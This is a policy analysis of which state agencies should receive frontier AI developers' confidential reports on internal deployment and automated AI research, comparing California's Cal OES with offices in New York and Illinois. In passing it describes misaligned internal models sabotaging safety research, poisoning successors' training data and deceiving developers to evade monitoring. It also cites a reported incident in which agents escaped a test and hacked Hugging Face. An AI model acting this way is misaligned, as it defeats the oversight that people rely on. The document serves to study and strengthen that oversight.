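# Choosing the government body that receives reports on AI developers' internal research

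## What developers would report and what a recipient needs

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use their own models internally before releasing them to the public, and some models are never released. This is usually called internal use or internal deployment. The form that worries governments most is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. Some laws already require developers to report on internal use to a government in confidence, and newer proposals would require more. Each law or proposal needs a recipient, the government body that gets the reports. California chose its emergency services office in a law called SB 53. Other candidates range from science agencies to intelligence services.

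### What an outsider can see

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 post, covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. According to EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

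Outsiders cannot resolve that caveat, because the task logs, the unreleased models and the people who decide what to delegate are all inside the company. OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish it, and another developer can choose to publish nothing. Drawing on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI* that outside evidence on automated AI research depends on patchy, voluntary company releases, and that existing reporting mandates do not focus on the indicators that matter. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organizations wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do." They were arguing for binding rules and had reason to put the point strongly. Still, models in internal use mostly do not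 reach the customers and independent testers who find faults in released ones.

A model that works on its developer's own systems may have access to model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and to the software that trains the next model. If it has learned the wrong goals, or an intruder has tampered with it, it could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successors' training data. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe these risks and propose what developers should disclose about them.

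Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the lab, whether or not it is public. These tasks shape the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or maintaining the systems that train models. Earlier papers counted a model only if the developer alone could use it. A reporting rule based on that definition would miss a released model that the developer uses to build the next one. However, the newer definition leaves out an unreleased model that only drafts memos, which the earlier one would include.

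### What a report could contain

Charnock and colleagues sort the contents into four categories, each with its own reasons for a developer to hesitate.

| Category | What a developer would report | Why it might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are ahead, for example in hacking; scores on tests of AI research work; the share of in-house computing for running models that goes to internal ones | Rivals could learn of a new training run, or speed up their own research in response |
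| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they work unsteered for seconds, hours or days; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | The answers could expose working methods, or show more autonomy than regulators like |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging and human sign-off; attempts to defeat those safeguards; results of tests for misaligned behavior | An attacker, or a misaligned model, could use the details to get around the safeguards |
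| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond | Weak internal processes would come to light |

Charnock and colleagues answer the right-hand column mostly by giving different readers different levels of detail. The public would get a high-level summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the detail through the kind of secure channels auditors already use. That deals with rivals and attackers reasonably well. As they concede, it does less for a developer whose practices are poor, because the regulator is the reader such a developer fears.

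For companies unwilling to answer everything, they name four questions to put first. What concerning behaviors does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them? How do its internal models differ in capability from its public ones? What safety mitigations are in place? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? These are sensible choices if the aim is to keep the burden low, but none of them covers how much of the research the models do. A developer could answer all four fully and still leave the recipient unsure whether agents run a tenth of its experiments or nearly all of them.

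### Summaries, incident reports and capability notices

Reports also differ in what triggers them. A periodic summary is due on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened. One example is the quarterly summary, under SB 53, of a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An incident report follows an event such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, usually within days or hours. A capability notice is due when a model becomes able to do something new and important, or when the company gives it a new kind of work, even if nothing has gone wrong.

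Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce. Reports triggered by changes can be more informative, but they rely on developers to monitor themselves, and frequent changes could tempt developers to rush their reports. "Significantly" would also need to be defined. Charnock and colleagues relay a suggestion to require an update whenever something invalidates the developer's last safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe to use. If little changed in a quarter, the developer would then need to send only a short confirmation.

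The choice of recipient depends partly on the kind of report. Incident reports require a recipient with staff on duty who can contact other agencies at night. Quarterly summaries are less urgent, and the recipient can wait a week for the right specialist to read them. Capability notices describe no victim or emergency, so a reader who does not know the technology may file one away without realizing that it matters.

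### Proposals for a recipient

In October 2026 ARI proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described it as giving Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work, while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. ARI's August blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had left open which office would handle oversight. Under that blueprint, Congress could put the oversight functions in a single authority, such as the Department of Commerce, or divide them among several federal bodies.

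The August blueprint describes the filings much more specifically. It borrows from the reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter and after important events. Each covered developer would file a confidential quarterly disclosure on the automation of its AI research, plus a notice within four business days of discovering a material change. A developer is covered if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

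Developers would mainly report measures that an auditor could check, most importantly the share of computing used for autonomous AI work in each area of research. This share comes closer to measuring how much the models do. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement these measures. Each filing would also report how much of the AI's output humans examine, whether they have the time and information to judge it, and whether they can step in before it enters the wider research effort.

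ARI names no single recipient, but under its plan the regulator could follow up a filing by examining the developer or hiring an accredited private examiner, and knowingly false statements would bring penalties. An office that can only receive documents would need new powers to do this job. The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to pass laws on transparency and incident reporting for automated AI research (*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026).

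*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addressed the question of recipients earlier, when an executive order from President Biden required developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and safety test results. It argued that reporting would make people aware of risks, push developers toward safer practice, and let policymakers see enough to regulate sensibly. Some of Kolt and Anderljung's colleagues on the paper worked at Google DeepMind, which would have had to file reports. Under the proposed scheme, developers that contributed information would receive safety information from the others, while details of how a company built its models would go only to government.

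Kolt and colleagues looked for four traits in a government recipient: information security, technical competence, governance capacity (the resources and legal authority to respond) and independence. Their American candidates included the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with White House offices, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and the Federal Trade Commission. They doubted that one body had to receive every report, since cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies, for example, might be better suited to reading reports in their fields.

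### Five tests for a recipient

Four of the five tests for judging a recipient are slightly adjusted versions of those four traits. Technical expertise is the ability of a body's own staff to understand a report and notice what is missing from it. When a report gives a figure like OpenAI's 46%, someone on staff has to know to ask which tasks it covers, who judged success and what changed since March.

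To keep reports secret, a body needs a public-records exemption, a provision that keeps a document from release under a freedom-of-information law. It also needs secure computers and a working need-to-know rule, under which only staff whose work requires a piece of information may see it. A legislature can write the exemption in a sentence, but the computers and the rule take money and discipline. Classification rules can help with both legal protection and practical security, though they mean fewer people can read the report.

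Kolt and colleagues defined independence broadly, as the incentive and motivation to carry out policy impartially. Here, a body counts as independent if it has no promotion mandate, meaning a legal or political duty to help an industry grow or a country lead in it. This test is narrower and easier to check. Officials with such a duty may still judge risks honestly, but bad news about the industry also reflects badly on their own work.

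A recipient also needs the power to act on a report or pass it on. Acting can mean demanding records, inspecting the company or ordering it to stop an activity. A body without those powers can still be useful if the law lets it hand the report quickly to one that has them.

Developers must also be willing to be candid with the body, a test that Kolt and colleagues did not list among their four traits. Candor matters because reports on internal use are hard to check. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can examine the models, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because SB 53 also makes developers publish their safety frameworks, which leaves a written record to hold them to. That seems too hopeful, since a written promise exposes a false report only if someone can also see the facts. Checking is possible when companies agree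 to it. METR, an independent evaluator, has assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with access to their most capable internal models. Without such access, the recipient depends on what the developer decides to write, and a developer can meet a legal requirement with a document that reveals little. ARI's blueprint tries to reduce the fear that leads developers to write such documents. It would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalize a truthful disclosure by itself.

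The tests can give different results. For example, suppose a developer reports: "Since September an unreleased model has designed and run half of our training experiments. Staff check one in five of its results before the next experiment begins. We have seen no attempt to evade monitoring."

Researchers at a government technical institute would probably focus on the report's second sentence. Half of the experiments might use only a small share of the lab's computing, if the model is given the ones that need little of it, but checking one result in five means that most of the work moves ahead before anyone looks at it. The institute may have no right to ask for the logs. A ministry charged with promoting the AI industry might have both the experts and the authority, but welcome the report as evidence that the country's leading lab is pulling ahead. An intelligence agency could keep the report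 more secure than either, which matters because a rival company or a foreign government would want to know how fast the lab is moving. However, the agency might also withhold the report from the civilian officials who could act on it.

Kolt and colleagues suggested sending different parts of a report to different bodies for cyber and biological risks. That would not help much with this report, because the figure of one half is both the trade secret and the part the safety regulator needs.

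An enforcement agency could demand a company's logs and fine it for lying. Knowing this, the company's lawyers might reduce a specific disclosure to "AI systems support a growing share of our research." The agency could not fine the company for that statement, because it is true. It could still demand the logs, but its staff would have to recognize from that vague statement that the logs were worth requesting.

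## California's Office of Emergency Services

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first US law of its kind on frontier AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and sends developers' reports on internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters and is best known for its work on wildfires and floods.

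### What developers must send

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. A developer is "large" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule," according to the act as quoted on the reporting page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developer picks the schedule and only has to tell Cal OES in writing.

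According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

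Automated AI research is not on that list. It matters only if the developer thinks it could lead to one of the listed harms, for example because a model that runs experiments might escape the developer's control. A company that rates this risk as low could say so without mentioning how much of its research the models do. The company must also publish a safety framework, which it writes itself, explaining how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

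Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority does not have to be Cal OES, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

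Few events qualify. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Only a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without causing harm, and it must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the event did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Because the threshold is so high, Cal OES will probably learn more about what happens inside the labs from the summaries than from the incident reports.

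### Who may read the reports

Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, sets the handling rules. Cal OES must run a confidential channel for the summaries and take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The section also exempts summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law. California has therefore met the secrecy test in law, but secrecy in practice depends on how secure Cal OES's computers are and how it applies the need-to-know rule.

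The two kinds of report receive different treatment once they arrive.

| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Large frontier developers |
| When | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Must Cal OES review them? | Yes, if they come from a developer | The section does not require it |
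| Who else may receive them? | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | The section does not name anyone |
| Do they appear in the annual report? | Yes, in anonymized and aggregated form | The section does not require it |

Cal OES may pass on an incident report, but it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section gives no similar permission for the summaries, which could be read to mean that Cal OES may not show one to the Attorney General or a federal agency. However, the need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without saying whose, so an official in another agency might qualify. Cal OES would do well to settle this before it receives a summary that someone else urgently needs to see.

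Someone at Cal OES presumably opens the summaries, but a legislator who wanted to know whether anyone had studied them would have no deadline to enforce and no document to request.

### How Cal OES replaced the Attorney General

California's lawmakers first tried to create a specialist body through SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have set up a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance, update the bill's scope and set standards for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group of experts. In March 2025, KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) listed the group's early suggestions. The group wanted lawmakers to consider making companies disclose risks, setting up independent evaluation and protecting whistleblowers. On reporting to government, it asked them only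 to assess whether the state needed a system.

That June, the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It outlined an approach now known as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and others check their claims.

Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of *SB 53* (2025) describes a version in which the Attorney General would receive and review incident reports, decide by regulation which developers the law covered, and bring every case for penalties. Developers would publish their internal-use assessments on their own websites rather than send them to an agency. They could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to describe and justify each redaction.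 From 2030, outside auditors would check each year whether large developers were following their own safety protocols.

Amendments on September 5, 2025, moved the incident reports to Cal OES and replaced the public assessments with confidential summaries, which also go to Cal OES. The Attorney General kept the whistleblower reports and the power to seek penalties, but lost the power to write regulations. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the law's definitions each year and advises the Legislature on changing them. The amendments also dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

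The committee's September analysis lists the change to confidential summaries among the ways lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied them. But the committee does not list the choice of Cal OES over the Attorney General as a concession. The most likely explanation for that choice is that companies would rather describe a failure to an office that cannot sue them. Lawmakers may also have thought it natural to send "incidents" to the office that handles emergencies, and may then have sent the summaries there too.

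The amendments came so late that the bill's fiscal analysis left out Cal OES's costs, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

The change to summaries lets developers write more frankly, because they can expect a few officials to read their work rather than their rivals. The September text also set a default interval of three months, whereas the July version had let each developer choose its own. However, the act requires only a summary, so developers do not have to include the extra detail that secrecy makes possible. Outside researchers, who might have noticed a weak assessment on a company's website, will also never see the summaries.

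The division of work also separates complaints from the summaries they concern. An employee who believes a company has misled Cal OES would normally go to the Attorney General, who may never have seen the company's summary. The Attorney General may pass the complaint to Cal OES, but the act does not expressly let Cal OES send the summary to the Attorney General.

The Attorney General can get evidence directly from the company. In the fall of 2026, Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the security and risks of its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Both actions followed a hack that was already public. His office would not automatically see a worrying statement in a confidential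 summary.

### The office's staff and experience

Cal OES is large, but little of its work concerns AI. According to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review, the governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it 1,914 positions and $3 billion, including $2.4 billion for grants and disaster funding. It also carries out the state's homeland security strategy and oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and a statewide system for assessing threats. That work gives it some practice in handling sensitive information about attacks and weak points.

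The budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up SB 53's two reporting channels. The budget description does not mention analyzing the reports. The money was for a fiscal year that began in July 2026, six months after developers' duties took effect. The same document proposed three positions and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for its part of SB 53.

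Two people could process the reports, but they may not be able to question what the reports say, since judging a summary might require understanding how a lab tests for deception or what its monitoring misses. Colleagues at the cybersecurity center can help when a report is about stolen model weights or a model's hacking, but they are less likely to know whether a lab's figure for automated research is plausible.

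At least one person at Cal OES has the right background. Michael Chen worked on frontier AI policy at the University of Oxford and, before joining Cal OES, helped write *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing laws like SB 53. The unit is so small that one such hire could determine whether anyone asks a developer a hard question, and it would lose much of its expertise if that person took a job at a lab. Two other contributors to the guide now work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

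Cal OES's experience outside AI is more reassuring. Tina Curry, its acting director, told a state senate hearing in March 2026 that the office increasingly acts before a disaster, for example by moving fire crews into place when forecasters warn of dangerous weather (transcript in CalMatters, *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5*, 2026). An office with this habit is less likely to ignore a report just because nobody has been hurt yet. But while fire officials know what a red flag warning means and which engines to send, nobody has worked out how Cal OES should respond when a company reports that its research agents now run for days without supervision.

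Cal OES is a state office with no intelligence service, so if a developer reported a suspicious intrusion, it could not search foreign communications for signs of who did it. Curry testified that Cal OES's threat and cybersecurity centers were in real-time contact with federal partners and the intelligence community, and were watching for attacks linked to the conflict in Iran. That contact should help with warnings about an attack on a lab. But it does not mean that Cal OES can see classified reporting on a foreign government's interest in the lab's models, which would also require staff with security clearances.

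The office has a poor record with large technical projects. Cal OES expected to finish a new statewide 911 system by 2022 and now plans to finish in 2030. The state has spent $456.6 million on it since 2019. Cal OES paused the project in late 2024 after problems that reportedly included lost and misrouted calls. Senate budget staff wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges."

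A reporting portal is far simpler to build than a 911 system, and Cal OES already has one running. Its cybersecurity center takes both kinds of report through what it calls a secure portal, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs developers there. The 911 project is more worrying for what it suggests about Cal OES's candor, because lawmakers will rely on the agency to tell them whether the reports are any good. The portal's public page does not say how many reports have arrived. A developer on the default schedule would have sent three or four summaries by the end of 2026.

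### What the office could do with a report

A developer that sent Cal OES the earlier example report, about an unreleased model that runs half of its training experiments, would be acting in unusually good faith, because SB 53 doesn't require that much. Cal OES would have solid legal grounds for keeping the report secret. With an analyst like Chen, it might also notice how little of the model's work the developer's staff check.

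It would then have to ask the developer for more. Section 22757.13 gives Cal OES no right to demand logs, interview staff, send in an examiner or order a company to stop. The Legislature removed the mandatory audits from SB 53, and the office cannot require a developer to let anyone check its summary. Cal OES therefore has less power than Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe when they write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. California has since passed SB 813, a law on independent organizations that verify AI models, but Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing in the law requires labs to undergo an audit.

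The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption rightly protects honest mistakes, but it also leaves a vague summary safer for a company than a precise one.

Developers have little to fear from Cal OES, which should make them more willing to be frank, but they have little reason to put effort into detailed reports because they get little in return. Kolt and colleagues proposed an exchange of safety information, whereas SB 53 provides only an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

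Cal OES does best on independence. It has no mandate to promote AI, and an emergency manager has no professional reason to welcome news that a California lab is pulling ahead. SB 53 assigned the planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support AI research and innovation, to the Government Operations Agency rather than to Cal OES.

Cal OES reports to the governor, and governors care about the state's AI industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but his September 2026 order on AI safety revived parts of it amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A Cal OES director who wanted to warn about a large employer would have to persuade the governor's staff first, or risk displeasing them.

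### Sorting incidents and tracking automated research

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider California's first choices unusually important because they will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of these choices is how to decide which incident reports to deal with first. They also urge California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may set off very rapid progress.

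These tasks overlap. SB 53 already does some sorting, since it requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. After that, the most useful item on the form may be whether the incident involved internal use, because an analyst could then compare the incident with the same company's latest summary. If a company had called its monitoring strong in September and reported in October that a model had evaded it, that report should be reviewed first, even if the immediate damage was small. An office that ranked incidents mainly by deaths and financial losses, as disaster agencies have good reason to do, might put it near the bottom.

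This kind of sorting requires people who have read the summaries closely and remember them. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters that SB 53's practical effect would depend heavily on how the state implemented and enforced it. This is especially true of the summaries, because nobody outside Cal OES can read them on the office's behalf.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close some of these gaps by extending SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover some serious events that cause no injury, but it would still leave out a model that quietly takes over most of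 a lab's research without breaking into anything.

The state's own recommendations go further. They came out on November 18, 2026, after the Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and Cal OES. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and would require companies to be more open about automated AI research.

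Cal OES is a reasonable place to put the shutdown power because its staff work through crises, and a shutdown order might have to go out at night. But a cap on automated research would depend on a technical judgment about how much of the work AI does and how well people still supervise it. A team of two could not make that judgment for several of the world's richest companies at once. If lawmakers want Cal OES to make it, they will have to give the office many more specialists and a right to see the evidence. Alternatively, they could give the job to another body and let Cal OES share the summaries with it.

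Any of this would need new legislation, and California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with a two-thirds vote as urgency measures. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to take up the recommendations.

By then, lawmakers will have Cal OES's first annual report, which is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, with names and sensitive details removed. It may be short because few events meet the threshold. The report does not have to mention the internal-use summaries, so legislators could vote on a cap on automated AI research without learning what the companies have told the state about that research.

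## New York's financial regulator and the Illinois law

New York and Illinois have passed their own versions of SB 53, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Dunne (2026), the three laws appear to be coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois an independent audit. All three use the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and neither definition mentions automated AI research. An event like the Hugging Face hack would therefore probably not have to be reported under the two newer laws either.

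The states differ more in who receives the reports. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. In Illinois, the emergency management agency receives them, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument is stronger for documents that developers publish than for the confidential internal-use summaries, which only a few officials will read.

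### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. It creates an as-yet unnamed office to carry out the act, which reports to the superintendent of the Department of Financial Services (DFS).

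Every three months, large frontier developers must send this office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may ask for a different schedule, but the office has to agree to it, which isn't required in California.

New York requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start before the company reaches a formal conclusion, as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, and that warning need not go to the DFS office either.

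The office can also write regulations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this power as broad. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could try to require some of what SB 53 leaves out, such as the share of research computing that AI agents use without supervision, or a notice when a model takes on a new kind of research. A developer might argue in court that such a rule goes beyond catastrophic risk. In response, the office could cite the legislature's findings, which describe incident reporting as a way for the government to keep watch as dangerous capabilities emerge.

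However, the act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the act should cover any model that New Yorkers can buy access to. But an unreleased model that a company builds and runs entirely in other states could fall outside the act, even if it does most of the company's research. If researchers in a New York office used the model, the company would have a much weaker case for excluding it. The office should decide early what counts as operating a model partly in New York, because it most needs reports on unreleased models.

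Large developers will pay for the office, with DFS dividing the cost among them. This could let the office fill more than the two positions proposed for Cal OES, without competing with other state programs for funding. Each large developer must also file a statement every two years that lists its major owners and gives contacts for official inquiries. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, a small amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Larger penalties require a lawsuit by the Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

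### Who else in New York could see the reports

New York gives its DFS office more freedom to share than California gives Cal OES. The office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James encouraged workers at AI companies to report dangerous activity confidentially (Fearn, 2026, *New York Attorney General Urges AI Whistleblowers to Come Forward*). If a worker told James that a company was hiding a model's behavior, the office could give her the company's summaries to compare with the complaint.

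New York's protections for secrecy are looser than California's. The New York office must take "reasonable" precautions to restrict the summaries to staff "authorized to know" their contents, while California requires "necessary" precautions and a specific need to know. The New York office may consider the risks to trade secrets and national security before sharing a report, but it does not have to.

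The public-records exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably see what lawmakers meant, since section 1421 deals mainly with documents that companies publish, but the legislature should correct the reference before it causes a dispute.

### What a financial regulator can and cannot do

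DFS examiners already inspect banks and insurers and handle confidential files about those companies' weaknesses. The department also enforces a cybersecurity regulation for the financial industry, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* points out. That regulation requires companies to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, so DFS has practice with early reports that are incomplete or partly wrong.

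This experience would help with the earlier example report, in which an unreleased model runs half of a lab's training experiments and staff check one in five of its results. A good bank examiner would see the checking as a problem of internal controls. Without a background in machine learning, the examiner could ask who chooses which results to check, what happens when a result fails, and whether the model can predict which ones people will look at.

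Some parts of the report require expertise in AI research to assess. An examiner without it would struggle to tell whether half of the experiments amounts to a large part of the lab's research, or whether "no attempt to evade monitoring" is meaningful given how the lab monitors the model. The RAISE Act does not require the office to employ AI researchers. The developers' fees could pay for some, but the office would have to recruit them from a field where the main employers are the developers that pay those fees.

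DFS's usual methods may not work for AI labs either. Banking law lets its examiners inspect banks, but the RAISE Act does not expressly give the new office the same right to inspect AI labs. According to Mondaq's description of her press release, Governor Hochul said the office would evaluate developers' compliance. Without access to logs or staff, it would have to rely mostly on what the companies send. It could use its regulations to demand more documents, but examiners learn a great deal from inspecting a bank's files in person.

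The department is also poorly placed to judge threats from foreign governments. If a summary mentioned unexplained access to model weights, DFS could recognize a possible breach but would need federal help to find out whether a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Under section 10(e), large frontier developers send their internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). Incident reports go to both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General within 72 hours, and both must review them. *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), a public explanation by the state's Senate Republicans, describes the same reporting arrangement.

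The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The developer must tell both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General about a different schedule, but the wording does not make clear whether IEMA-OHS must approve the schedule itself or only later updates to it.

The Attorney General's access to the summaries is also unclear. Section 10(e) names only IEMA-OHS as the recipient, and the section on sharing mentions only incident reports. Yet the act requires both offices to limit access to "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know, which would make little sense if the Attorney General could never hold one. The two offices must consult on the confidential channel for the summaries and could settle the question then.

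The duty to send summaries appears to begin on January 1, 2027, because section 10(e) has no start date of its own and takes effect with the act as a whole. On the default schedule, the first summaries would arrive by about the end of March 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the law's main duties start in 2028, and the act gives that date for safety frameworks and audits.

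The Illinois law requires a summary of "any assessment." A developer that already assesses internal use under its California framework would therefore have a weak argument that it has nothing to summarize until its Illinois framework is due in 2028.

The Illinois law also lacks New York's requirement that a model have a connection to the state. Its summary duty covers a large developer's internal use of a model without mentioning where the model runs, so it fits unreleased models better.

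### The Illinois audit

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with section 10, which includes the duty to send summaries and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety and can see whatever unredacted material it reasonably needs. It could therefore compare a summary with the assessment it summarizes, which Cal OES has no right to do.

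The state may not learn everything the auditor finds, because the company can remove trade secrets and security details from the audit report before sending the required copy to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. Those removals could easily include figures on how much research the models do. The auditor also checks mainly whether the company has followed its own framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that some labs' published commitments are too vague to audit, and suggests that IEMA-OHS issue nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

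IEMA-OHS may be able to offer only guidance, because the act gives it no general power to write regulations. Its funding source is similar to that of New York's regulator, since large developers must cover the cost of administering the act. Employees who work on safety incidents may also take concerns directly to IEMA-OHS, where staff could check them against the company's summaries.

### The two recipients compared

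| Test | New York's DFS office | Illinois's IEMA-OHS |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Knows internal controls and cyber incidents; would need to hire AI researchers | Knows emergencies and homeland security; would need to hire AI researchers, though auditors will supply some expertise from 2028 |
| Secrecy | Looser access rule, wide freedom to share and a probable error in the public-records exemption | Specific need-to-know rule and a clear exemption; no express permission to share summaries |
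| Independence | No mandate in the act to promote AI | No mandate in the act to promote AI |
| Power to act | Can require new kinds of reports and send summaries to the Attorney General; no express right to inspect | No general rulemaking power; receives redacted audit reports |
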